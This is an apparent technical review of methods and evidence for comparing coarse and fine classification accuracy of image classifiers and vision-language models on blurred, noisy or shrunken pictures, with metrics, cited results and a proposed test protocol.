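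Summing probabilities favours large groups, increasingly so as the picture gets worse and the probabilities even out. With completely even probabilities, the dogs in this example would always win by 120 to 20. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) therefore averages the probabilities within each of 16 everyday categories. Bayes' rule justifies this. A network trained on equally common labels treats each label as equally likely in advance, which makes "dog" far more likely than "bird", whereas the experiment shows all 16 categories equally often. To correct the mismatch, a researcher can divide each category's starting probability of 1/16 equally among its labels and reweight the network's outputs accordingly, which amounts to averaging. If the groups are equal in size, summing and averaging give the same answer.

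Another option is to train a separate coarse classifier. In *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023) trained one ResNet-18 to name 1,010 species and another to name their 72 genera. They then multiplied each species' probability by that of its genus and rescaled the results to add up to one. This reduced the species error from 36.4% to 35.3%, so the coarse network must have weighted the genera differently from the species network on some pictures. Two outputs of one network can also conflict, as *SGNet* (2021) reports for a network with separate branches for broad and narrow classes. When a fine answer can be right while the coarse one is wrong, coarse accuracy no longer has to be higher than fine accuracy.

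That makes a separate classifier a tougher test, but the two classifiers have had different training, so a gap between them could come from the training rather than the image. *Partial success in closing the gap* avoids retraining even the last layer, because choices such as the training settings could bias the result, and because in one small network, ShuffleNet, that layer contains more than half of the adjustable weights. Training one network on both levels at once could widen the gap by lowering fine accuracy. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a coarse training goal did lower it.

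If researchers train two networks, they should keep everything else the same. In one experiment in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), the networks share the same convolutional design and differ only in the last layer, which has two outputs for the coarse task and eight for the fine one. The experiment scores both networks on the coarse labels, summing the fine network's probabilities within each coarse class. This shows how training on finer labels affects coarse accuracy, not how much fine accuracy a single network has lost.

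### The number of options

Chance correction removes the benefit of lucky guesses, but it doesn't make a 10-way choice as hard as a 100-way choice. With more options, there are more chances for a wrong one to look best. Suppose each option receives a score with bell-curve noise, and the correct option's score is on average one standard deviation above each of the others. This corresponds to a sensitivity of d′ = 1, however many options there are. The accuracy is then:

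| Options | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.07 |

Corrected accuracy would thus be about 0.2 higher on a separate 10-way coarse test than on a 100-way fine test, even though the system distinguished the right answer from each wrong one equally well in both. This problem affects separately trained classifiers and models that choose from a list, but not coarse answers derived from fine ones, as in the earlier calculation.

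The simplest solution is to offer the same number of options at both levels. The network might choose between a bald eagle and nine other kinds of bird in the fine test, and between birds and nine other groups in the coarse test. Researchers can do this with an ordinary classifier by ignoring the probabilities of all other labels, as Geirhos and colleagues did for every ImageNet label outside their 16 categories.

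Another useful check is to run the fine test with nine wrong answers from other groups, such as a truck and a teapot. The fine label stays the same, but the alternatives look less like the pictured object. If blur reduces accuracy no more in this version than in the coarse test, the similarity of the alternatives explains the gap, much as it did when people looked for dogs among pictures without other animals.

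A fair comparison should also control separately for visual similarity. Sofer and colleagues showed with photographs of scenes that a simple measure of edges could predict when people's coarse advantage would reverse. For networks, a researcher could use a similar measure to find pairs of broad classes and pairs of narrow classes that are equally hard to separate, and then degrade the images in both. The measure should be independent of the network being tested, because matching the pairs by that network's final-layer activity could remove the difference the researcher wants to explain.

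### A network that answers "dog" to everything

ResNet-152's habit of falling back on "bottle" or "dog" when pictures are very noisy can distort coarse scores. Consider the extreme case of a network that gives a single answer to every picture. The 16 categories that Geirhos and colleagues used include five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant) and 11 kinds of object. With equally many pictures of each, the scores would be:

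| Constant answer | Correct out of 16 categories | Correct on animal or object | Correct on animal pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6% | 31% | 100% |
| Bottle | 6% | 69% | 0% |

A network that always answers "dog" ignores the picture. Tested only on pictures of the five animals, it would still score 100% on coarse accuracy, however strong the noise, but only 20% on fine accuracy. A network that always answers "bottle" also ignores the picture, yet it scores well above 50% on animal or object across the full set because most of the pictures show objects.

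Measuring sensitivity (d′) reveals both cases. The network that always answers "dog" responds "animal" to every truck as well as to every animal, so its d′ is zero. Averaging the accuracy on animals with the accuracy on objects also works, because it gives exactly 50% in both cases.

Less extreme biases are harder to spot, so Geirhos and colleagues measured how evenly the answers were spread, using entropy:

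H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all answers that went to category i. Entropy is four bits when all 16 categories are used equally often and zero when every answer is the same. As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed fairly evenly spread across the categories, while those of all three networks became more lopsided. High entropy doesn't prove good vision, because random answers also reach four bits. When the researchers made a network's answers more varied by sampling them from its probabilities, accuracy fell sharply.

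This kind of bias may be common. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's output often approaches a constant, close to the best guess possible without any input. For a classifier with equally common labels, that would be a nearly even spread of probabilities, and summing them within each group would favour the group with the most labels. But this can't fully explain ResNet-152's bias, because its most frequent answer changed with the type of noise, and Geirhos and colleagues found that the frequency of the categories in training did not fully account for the biases.

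### Floors and ceilings

Even a properly corrected gap can change when the pattern of errors does not. Suppose that, in the example with 100 classes in 10 groups, half of the errors stay in the right group at every strength of blur. The corrected gap is only 0.05 at 90% fine accuracy, because there are few errors, but it is 0.36 at 20%. The gap is eight times as large, even though the same share of errors stays in the right group. Researchers should therefore report w alongside the gap, and compare w with w₀.

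At the other extreme, coarse and fine accuracy both approach chance, and the gap between them shrinks again. *Partial success in closing the gap* leaves out the easiest version of each test and all versions in which people averaged below 20% accuracy. For blur, this removed the original pictures and the two strongest settings, with standard deviations of 15 and 40 pixels. The rule was meant for comparing people's errors with those of networks, which is pointless once people are guessing, but it also helps when comparing coarse and fine accuracy. Coarse accuracy often stays near its ceiling while fine accuracy is already falling, so comparing them at a single blur strength can be misleading.

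An alternative is to compare the degradation strengths at which each corrected score falls to the same value, such as 0.5. If the fine score falls to 0.5 at a blur of 3 pixels and the coarse score does so at 10, coarse classification tolerates more blur, and this comparison doesn't depend on one arbitrary test condition.

The choice of coarse level also matters. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* (2024) plots accuracy at every level as it merges classes. At the broadest levels, accuracy approaches 100% even with ordinary training, because only a few very different classes remain. Such a curve shows whether a result depends on choosing "animal" instead of "bird".

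### Measuring how bad a mistake is

Some researchers score each mistake by its distance in the class tree instead of fixing one coarse level. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) uses the lowest common ancestor of the predicted and true classes, which is the narrowest category that contains both. Its height is the number of steps down to its furthest fine class. In a simple tree, mistaking a bald eagle for a golden eagle might have a height of 1 (both are eagles), and mistaking it for a vulture a height of 2 (both are birds of prey). If the network mistakes it for a truck, the lowest common ancestor is the top of the tree. Mistake severity is the average height over the pictures the network got wrong.

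Averaging only over the errors has a perverse effect, as Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, pointed out. Suppose a model makes m mistakes with a total height of D, and a second model makes the same mistakes plus n others with a total height of d. The second model has the better (lower) severity whenever

d/n < D/m

A model can improve its severity score by making additional mistakes that are milder than its average mistake. Perotti and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model that gets every picture wrong has a better severity score than a model that makes only one mistake. The first model always chooses something similar, such as an oak for a maple, while the second model's one mistake is calling a maple a rocket.

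In Garg and colleagues' results on a set of 1,010 species, an ordinary network had an error rate of 36.4% and a severity of 2.39. A network trained with "soft labels", which give partial credit to related species, had a lower severity of 1.82 but an error rate of 74.7%.

Blur can produce the same illusion in a single network. Suppose a network makes 10 mistakes of height 6 on 100 clear photographs, so that severity is 6. If blur adds 30 mistakes of height 1, severity drops to (60 + 30)/40 = 2.25. The network's mistakes are now less severe on average, although it still makes the original 10 and 30 more.

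Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging the distance over all pictures, counting correct answers as zero. In the blur example, this average rises from 0.6 to 0.9, as it should. For the 1,010 species, it is 0.87 for the ordinary network and 1.36 for the one with soft labels. But Garg and colleagues object that this average mostly follows accuracy, because it equals the error rate multiplied by the average severity of the mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues found that the average and accuracy were almost perfectly aligned, and a similar finding led the ImageNet organisers to drop rankings based on this kind of measure in 2011.

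*Hier-COS* (2025) repeats both criticisms and adds that severity has no fixed scale and depends on the tree. In Garg and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network had a severity of 2.39 on the species, whose tree has eight levels, and 7.05 on a subset of ImageNet with 13 levels. We can't tell from these scores which network made worse mistakes. Counting the errors at each height of the tree is more informative. When Karthik and colleagues did this for species, they found that soft labels left the number of severe mistakes roughly unchanged and added many mild ones.

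The rule for choosing an answer from a network's class probabilities affects severity too. Karthik and colleagues tested one that picks the class with the lowest expected distance from the truth, given those probabilities. It always picks a class whose probability is above 0.5, so it can change the answer only when the network is less certain. In Garg and colleagues' tests, it reduced severity on the species from 2.39 to 2.33 without retraining and with almost no change in accuracy. Degraded pictures often make networks less certain, so the choice of rule could matter more for them.

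Models that answer in words need another measure, because their answers can be more or less specific. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares the path from the top of the tree to the model's answer with the path to the true class. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and hierarchical recall is the share of the true path that the answer covers. If the true path is thing, animal, bird, eagle, bald eagle, then "bird" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/5. "Vulture", placed directly under bird, has the same recall but a precision of 3/4, because its last step is wrong. Both numbers are necessary, since a model that answered "thing" to every picture would have perfect precision.

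### A test protocol

A researcher who wants to know whether coarse recognition withstands degradation better than fine recognition could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the class tree and the coarse level before testing. Use groups with equal numbers of classes, and equally many test pictures per class.
2. Run one unchanged network on the same pictures at full quality and at several strengths of each degradation. Save all the probabilities, not just the top answer.
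3. Work out the coarse answer both from the top label and from the average probability in each group. Report the results of a separately trained coarse classifier on their own.
4. Give the corrected score at each level, the gap between them, and the share of fine errors that stay in the right group. Calculate d′ for each coarse and fine category as well.
5. Shuffle the classes among the groups 1,000 times, and check whether the real groups beat the range of random scores.
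6. Repeat the test with equal numbers of options at both levels, and then with coarse and fine pairs matched for visual similarity.
7. Check how often the network gives each answer. Base conclusions on strengths at which neither level is close to chance or to a perfect score.
8. Count the mistakes at each distance in the tree, and show these counts next to any average.

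## What do image classifiers still get right on degraded images?

Even on clear photographs, image classifiers often confuse similar things but seldom confuse very different ones. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), Wen, Lekkala and colleagues sorted 253 ImageNet labels into 10 superclasses: bird, boat, car, cat, dog, fruit, fungus, insect, monkey and truck. A ResNet-18 they trained to choose among the superclasses got 96.52% of the test pictures right, while another trained to choose among all 253 labels got 71.18%.

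Random guessing would score 10% on the coarse task and 0.4% on the fine task. After correction for chance, the scores are 0.96 and 0.71, so lucky guesses explain very little of the difference. The sizes of the superclasses matter more. Dogs make up 5,800 of the 12,650 test images, so a network that always answered "dog" would score 46% on the coarse task. When each superclass counts equally, coarse accuracy is 92.4%. Accuracy was lowest for trucks, at 78.9%, because the network classified 17.7% of them as cars.

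Wen and colleagues inferred from the two scores that most errors stay within a superclass. The scores come from separate networks, so this is weaker evidence than checking the superclass of each wrong label. Another of their experiments supports the conclusion. They trained ten more networks, one for each superclass, and gave every picture to the network for its true superclass. This ruled out confusion between superclasses, but accuracy rose only from 71.18% to 75.07%, so about 25 of the original 29 points of error remained. Both of the original networks had also started from weights trained on ImageNet's fine labels, so even the coarse one had learned from more than broad categories.

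The share of errors that are near misses depends on what the images show. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) groups labels that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. Confusions within these groups account for up to 88% of errors on organisms, but only up to 50% of errors on artifacts. This suggests that a test made up mostly of animals will produce a larger coarse-fine gap than one made up of tools and furniture. It doesn't show that networks treat "animal" as a special category, because the groups are based partly on visual similarity.

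How close a model's wrong answers on clear pictures are to the right ones may also help to predict how it copes with unusual pictures. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) tested 36 ordinary image classifiers and 39 vision-language models. They measured how far each model's wrong answers on ImageNet were from the true labels in the WordNet tree, then measured its exact-label accuracy on five other collections, including sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions.

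On ObjectNet, the distance of the errors accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy between models, while ImageNet accuracy accounted for 27%. Distance was also the better predictor on three of the other four collections. On the remaining one, which closely resembles ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 96% of the variation and distance for 34%.

Shi and colleagues explain this using the example of an ostrich. A model that has linked ostriches with grass may mistake one for a lion, while a model that responds to long legs and a long neck may mistake it for a flamingo. A drawing still shows the legs and neck but may leave out the grass. General differences between ordinary classifiers and vision-language models could also account for part of the correlation.

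WordNet may not be essential. When Shi and colleagues replaced it with trees built by clustering a model's own image features, the average correlation with ObjectNet accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.93, with a larger drop on sketches and artworks. None of the five collections consists of blurred or noisy photographs, so it is unclear whether models with milder errors also cope better with a loss of detail.

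### Shrinking the picture

LR0.FM is the broadest test of classification on small pictures. Pathak and colleagues shrank pictures from 15 datasets to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels on each side, then tested 66 versions, called backbones, of 10 families of image-text models. The datasets range from ImageNet to car models, pet breeds, textures and satellite images. The models worked as zero-shot classifiers, matching each picture to a list of labels without any training on that dataset.

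Most of the loss came below 64 pixels, with the steep falls described earlier at 32 and 16. The version of EVA-CLIP that averaged 69.6% at full size scored 68.8% at 128 pixels and 65.2% at 64, although a 64-pixel picture has only 8% as many pixels as the original. Larger models generally held up better. Models designed for larger input pictures did worse than their standard versions, perhaps because the software had to enlarge the small pictures more.

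Artificially restoring the missing detail made classification worse. Pathak and colleagues ran 16-pixel pictures through five programs that try to reconstruct a sharp image. EVA-CLIP's score in this version of the test fell from 25.0% to between 8.8% and 20.9%, depending on the program. The programs add plausible but invented detail, which a classifier can't distinguish from real detail.

Pathak and colleagues describe the models' wrong answers as semantically reasonable even at 16 pixels, but they illustrate this claim with individual mistakes, such as confusing an orange with a banana or a bubble with a balloon, and don't measure it. An orange and a banana belong to the same broad category, fruit, but a bubble and a balloon mainly share a shape. The appendix adds examples they chose to show how useful the models remain at low resolution, along with some real-world pictures for which several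 predictions are simply wrong. They don't report what share of all errors was reasonable, or define "reasonable" precisely enough for anyone to count such errors.

The closest result to a coarse accuracy score comes from a test on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. At 16 pixels, EVA-CLIP ranked the right breed first for 52% of the pictures and in its top five for 85%. Five random guesses would include the right breed 14% of the time, so the model still had useful information about many pictures it got wrong. But the top five can include both cats and dogs, so the 85% doesn't measure how often the model could tell a cat from a dog.

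Pathak and colleagues also compared each layer's activity in one version of EVA-CLIP for shrunken and full-size pictures, and found that it changed most in the early layers. They then added adjustable numbers to the model and trained them to compensate for the missing detail. At 16 pixels, the model kept on average 42.4% of its full-size accuracy when these additions began near the input, 38.4% when they began at the last block of layers, and 38.0% without them. This fits the idea that the damage starts early, but the additions continued through all later layers, so starting earlier also meant adding more of them.

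Deep-layer activity can be similar overall and still lack the differences that matter for a decision. The similarity therefore does not show that the deep layers preserve the broad category after the early ones have lost the detail. In the same model, the final features for different kinds of food overlapped at 32 and 16 pixels. Pathak and colleagues mapped only foods, so their result does not establish whether food remained distinct from other categories, such as animals.

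### When a failing model looks robust

A common measure of robustness divides accuracy on degraded pictures by accuracy on clear ones. Pathak and colleagues show that this measure can be very misleading when a model does poorly even on clear pictures. On a set of 100 aircraft types, where guessing gives 1%, one version of ALBEF, another image-text model, scored 2.7% at full size and 1.0% at 16 pixels. It therefore kept 37% of its accuracy, almost the same share as EVA-CLIP kept on average across the 15 datasets, even though it could hardly recognise the aircraft at full size.

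To correct for this, Pathak and colleagues multiply the ratio by

1 − exp(−200 E²)

where E is full-size accuracy minus chance. For ALBEF, E is 0.017, and the score falls from 37% to 2%. The correction is less effective on a set of satellite images with 10 classes. There, another version of ALBEF scored 17.4% at full size and 17.3% at 16 pixels, and its robustness score was still 66% after the correction.

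The formula also does not detect when a model starts well and ends up guessing, because it checks only the full-size accuracy. This could seriously distort a comparison of coarse and fine labels. Suppose a network falls from 100% accuracy to guessing at both levels. It would keep 50% of its accuracy when choosing between animal and vehicle, but only 1% when choosing among 100 species. The correction would leave both scores almost unchanged, so coarse recognition would seem far more robust even though the network was guessing at both levels.

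### Animals or vehicles, indoors or outdoors

Some studies test broad categories directly. In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) asked 14 people and four networks to sort 576 photographs into animals and vehicles. The people saw each photograph for 800 ms and had unlimited time to answer. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet and adapted them to the task with 3,130 clear photographs.

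De Cesarei and colleagues removed the high or low spatial frequencies from each photograph, or mixed its phase with random noise. They estimated the setting at which accuracy reached 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The published frequency thresholds have no units, but they fit base-2 logarithms of the filter settings, so the values shown here are converted to cycles per picture on that basis.

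| | Low frequencies only: upper limit needed | High frequencies only: lower limit tolerated | Phase noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 65 | 58% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18 | 13 | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 11 | 42% |
| VGG-16 | 21 | 14 | 37% |
| AlexNet | 35 | 11 | 34% |

The networks needed somewhat more detail than people did to classify blurred pictures. The difference was much larger when only high frequencies remained. People could still classify the pictures when the filter removed everything below 65 cycles, which leaves little more than fine outlines, while the networks needed frequencies as low as 11 to 14 cycles.

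How much a network relies on low frequencies also depends on the pictures it has learned from. In a second experiment, De Cesarei and colleagues "whitened" all the training and test pictures by strengthening the high frequencies until all frequencies were about equally strong. ResNet-50 could then do without everything below 38 cycles, compared with 11 before, but it coped less well with blur and needed detail up to 34 cycles instead of 20. The broad task was the same in both experiments, so the task alone does not explain the reliance on low frequencies.

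In *Assessing Neural Network Scene Classification from Degraded Images*, Tadros, Cullen and colleagues (2019) used a different broad distinction, between indoor and outdoor scenes. They made 35 versions of each of 200 photographs by adding blur or noise, shuffling blocks of pixels, covering the picture with a grid or changing its colours. One network, PlacesNet, had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchen and valley. To get a coarse answer, the researchers took its five most probable scenes and checked whether most were indoor or outdoor. A smaller network, InOutNet, had learned only the two broad labels. For comparison, they trained one simple classifier on 512 measurements of edges and another on only the picture's average hue, saturation and brightness.

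| | Original photographs | All versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| PlacesNet (205 scenes) | 98.5% | 74.1% |
| InOutNet (indoor or outdoor) | 98.0% | 76.3% |
| Edge measurements | 88.0% | 63.5% |
| Average colour | 69.0% | 67.6% |

Training on the broad labels alone gave InOutNet only a small advantage. Tadros and colleagues could also have scored PlacesNet on fine labels for the same pictures, but they report only indoor/outdoor scores.

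At the strongest blur, InOutNet classified every picture as an outdoor scene, with high confidence. The training set had equal numbers of indoor and outdoor pictures, so class imbalance did not cause this bias. Tadros and colleagues suggest that the network treated the absence of medium-sized detail as a sign of a large, open space.

The classifier that used only average colour (three numbers per image) beat both networks and people at the strongest blur and the strongest shuffling. The images therefore still contained some information about the broad category that the networks failed to use, so a fall in coarse accuracy does not prove that this information is gone.

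Older studies comparing networks with people are still useful for the kinds of errors they describe, but not as evidence of how networks compare with people today. Tadros and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dodge and Karam in which networks did worse than people on blurred and noisy pictures, even after extra training on such pictures. PlacesNet uses the AlexNet design from 2012. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reported in 2021 that the best networks had overtaken people on most of its sets of distorted pictures.

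### Blurred pictures and unfamiliar species

A network can also get the broad category wrong when the picture is clear, for example because it has never seen that kind of animal before. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) compared this failure with the effects of image corruption. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on other subtypes. In their simplest example, a network learns "animal" from birds and cats and "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, then has to classify a deer and a ship.

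In the largest experiment, ResNet-50 learned 25 broad categories from 383 ImageNet subtypes. It correctly classified 91.0% of new pictures of those subtypes, but only 60.7% of pictures of subtypes it had not been trained on. Its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer, fell much less, from 93.4% to 82.3%.

To see whether this happens whenever accuracy falls, Su and colleagues applied Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions to pictures of the familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they estimated the strength that would reduce accuracy as much as the unfamiliar subtypes had, and left out any corruption whose five strengths didn't span that loss. At this matched loss, corruption reduced confidence by 18.6 points and unfamiliar subtypes by 10.8. Averaged over four datasets, the reductions were 17.3 and 9.9 points.

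Corrupting an image lowers both accuracy and confidence, but confidence falls less. Accuracy dropped by about 30 points and confidence by only 19, so the network was overconfident on corrupted images, and it was even more overconfident on unfamiliar subtypes. A system that refers images to a person whenever confidence is low would therefore catch a larger share of the errors caused by blur than of those caused by a new species.

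The experiment also gives reason to doubt that these networks had learned a general idea of each broad category. On a set of 17 categories of living things, with only two subtypes of each in training, ResNet-50's coarse accuracy dropped from 89.2% to 56.8% on unfamiliar subtypes. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the training data included an average of 137 species in each of 25 orders, and accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 63.6%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that networks identify broad categories partly by resemblance to subtypes in their training data. Su and colleagues trained their main networks only on broad labels, so the coarse answers can't be compared with fine ones.

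### The missing comparison

None of the experiments so far gives coarse and fine accuracy for one network on the same blurred or noisy photographs. ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, would be an obvious dataset for measuring both, but a limited literature search found no study that groups its labels into broad classes and reports the two accuracies at each level of corruption. Such a study may exist, particularly among the newest papers.

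Two studies come close to answering this question. One of them, *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks* (2023), plots fine and superclass accuracy for the same altered images. However, the alterations are adversarial, meaning that an algorithm calculates small pixel changes to make the network fail. Such changes can mislead a network even when a person sees hardly any difference, so the results don't show what happens when the image loses detail.

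In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 19 kinds of ordinary corruption at five strengths to the pictures in CIFAR-100. For each strength, they measured the share of wrong answers that stayed in the right group, which is w from the previous section.

Abreu and colleagues mainly compared ways of training networks. At the mildest strength, an ordinary network kept more of its errors in the right group than the two others did on 11 of the 19 corruptions. At the greatest strength, it did so on only four, and a network with extra training on confusions between related classes did better than it on 15. The ranking of networks on clear or slightly degraded pictures is therefore a poor guide to which one will keep the largest share of its errors in the right group on badly degraded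 ones.

The main text plots w as curves but doesn't print its values or give the fine accuracy needed to convert it into coarse accuracy. The missing numbers could change coarse accuracy considerably. In the results of Perotti and colleagues, about 38% of an ordinary network's errors on clear CIFAR-100 pictures stayed in the right group. If noise reduced fine accuracy to 30%, coarse accuracy would be 57% with w still at 38%, but only 44% with w at 20%.

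An existing kind of network could fill the gap. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* measures one network's accuracy at several levels of the class hierarchy, which on iNaturalist gives seven classification tasks from a single set of predictions. Repeating the procedure on blurred, noisy and shrunken copies of the same photographs would show how much degradation classification at each level can withstand.

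## Do vision-language models show the same pattern?

A researcher can ask a vision-language model about each level directly. Given a photograph of a toyon, a Californian shrub, the model can name the species in answer to one question and the family in answer to another. No table converts the fine answer into the coarse one, so the two can disagree, and coarse accuracy can be lower than fine accuracy. In *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) use the toyon as an example of a plant whose species a model may get right while getting its order, family or genus wrong.

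Separate questions also test vocabulary. To give the toyon's family, a model has to recognise the plant and link toyons to Rosaceae, the rose family.

### Accuracy from class to species

In most tests, accuracy still falls as the labels get narrower. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, wrote 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images. On photographs of 200 bird species, the open model InternVL3 correctly answered 99.8% of multiple-choice questions about the biological class (bird or insect, for example), 90.8% about the genus and 61.2% about the species. On true-or-false questions, its accuracy fell from 99.8% for the class to 62.5% for the species, where guessing would give about 50%. These scores varied by less than one point across ten wordings of the questions. The decline also appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,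 and in tests on plants and animals that started at the kingdom level.

However, the wrong answers also became more similar to the right one at each step. At the class level, the alternative to a bird was an animal such as an insect. At the genus level, it was another kind of bird, such as a gull instead of an albatross. At the species level, it was another member of the same genus, such as a Laysan albatross instead of a black-footed one. Ashtiani and colleagues had the same problem with their ducks, pigeons and cars. The decline shows that similar birds are hard to tell apart, but not that the level of the label itself matters.

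### The right species and the wrong family

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, kept the wrong answers difficult at every level. They wrote about a million questions with four options each, all from the same level of the class tree. Their main measure, hierarchical consistent accuracy, is the share of pictures for which a model answers correctly at every level:

consistent accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

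Here N is the number of pictures, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer for picture i at level j is correct and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product zero. The table gives accuracy on the narrowest label, followed by consistent accuracy. "7B" means a model has about seven billion parameters.

| Model | Birds (4 levels) | Plants (6 levels) | ImageNet artifacts (up to 7 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.5% / 43.8% | 41.6% / 17.7% | 85.2% / 16.5% |
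| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.0% / 66.4% | 55.0% / 32.8% | 85.6% / 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% / 82.0% | 63.0% / 35.5% | 86.1% / 27.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 80.4% / 4.3% | 28.1% / 0.2% | 83.6% / 9.1% |

When Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the right plant species, it still made at least one mistake at a broader level 40% of the time (1 − 32.8/55.0). The two figures in each pair would be equal if the coarse answers followed from the fine ones.

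Small models from 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B identified 30.2% of plant species but got all six levels right for only 6.5% of the pictures. *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that two small models, even after extra training, answered correctly at 51% and 62% of the levels on average but were fully consistent on only 2.0% and 5.8% of pictures.

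A model can have low consistency without being worse at broad categories. A model that was right 90% of the time at each of six levels, with unrelated errors, would be right at all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent on plants even though it had a large coarse advantage, choosing correctly for 98.8% of pictures at the broadest level and 41.6% at the species level.

Lucky guesses also exaggerate the inconsistency, because a model that guesses the species correctly may still get the family wrong. Chance accuracy is 25% with four options. Correcting for it lowers GPT-4o's accuracy on bird species from 87.3% to 83%, close to its consistent accuracy of 82.0%. It lowers Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on plant species from 41.6% to 22%, compared with a consistent accuracy of 17.7%. On both birds and plants, luck could explain about half or more of the difference between species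 accuracy and consistent accuracy for GPT-4o and both Qwen models. This estimate is rough because a model can often rule out some of the options.

Luck can't explain the results on ImageNet artifacts, such as tools and machines. GPT-4o got 86.1% of the narrowest labels right but answered correctly at only 70.5% of levels on average, so it did worse on the broader labels. Li and colleagues blame the questions, one of which offers "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment" for a desktop computer, though only "machine" is marked correct. Tan and colleagues add that many of these photographs show several objects, and a question about a broad category may fit the wrong object.

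OpenCLIP's results on birds probably have more to do with how common the names are. It chose the right species for 80.4% of the pictures, but its scores imply an average of only about 36% on order, family and genus, where guessing gives 25%. OpenCLIP learned from captions on the web, which presumably mention the black-footed albatross far more often than its order, Procellariiformes. It could have done much better with a common name for the group, such as "seabird".

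### How the wrong options set the difficulty

To find difficult wrong options, Tan and colleagues used SigLIP, another image-text model, to pick the three incorrect labels that best matched each photograph. They then repeated the test with wrong options picked at random from the same level. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored as follows:

| | Similar wrong options | Random wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 65.5% | 97.2% |
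| All four levels, birds | 43.8% | 82.3% |
| Plant species | 41.6% | 93.8% |
| All six levels, plants | 17.7% | 70.1% |

Accuracy on plant species more than doubled between the two versions, although the photographs, correct answers and number of options were the same. With similar options, the model averaged about 86% on the order, family and genus of birds, so it was more accurate on a species question with easily distinguished options than on broader questions with similar ones. Macé and colleagues found a similar pattern in people looking for dogs.

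When the model chose the right plant species from random options, it still misclassified the plant at a broader level 25% of the time. Few of those correct species answers could have been lucky guesses, so this is better evidence of a real failure than the results with similar options.

Accuracy also depends on the question format. When Tan and colleagues removed the options and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write its own answer, it named only 22.0% of the bird species and 3.9% of the plant species. In another version, the model answered yes or no to each of the four options separately, and an answer counted only if it said yes to the right option and no to the rest. Its accuracy on bird species was then 51.7%, and its consistent accuracy fell to 16.2%.

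### Where the detail gets lost

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers find out what information is available at each stage by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activity at that stage.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, used probes to compare coarse and fine recognition. Their coarse test covered everyday objects such as dogs and aeroplanes, and their fine tests covered dog breeds and bird species. Guessing would give 6.6% in all three, so the number of options can't explain the differences between them. These are the results for the 7B version of LLaVA-NEXT, an open model:

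| | Everyday objects | Dog breeds | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 97.3% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Probe after the projector | 96.6% | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| Probe on the language model's output | 94.1% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Written answer | 94.1% | 31.0% | 18.0% |

Everyday objects were only about 7 points ahead of breeds and species at the image encoder, but 63 and 76 points ahead in the written answers. Most of this model's advantage on coarse categories in clear photographs therefore arises after the image encoder, so a coarse-fine gap in a model's answers can't be used to measure what its image encoder can distinguish.

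Chandhok and colleagues think the training of the projector and language model causes the problem. Only 0.17% of the examples in one version of LLaVA's fine-tuning data were about dog breeds. A larger language model helped, but LLaVA-NEXT with 34 billion parameters still named only 49.4% of the breeds, while a probe on its image encoder identified 91.0%.

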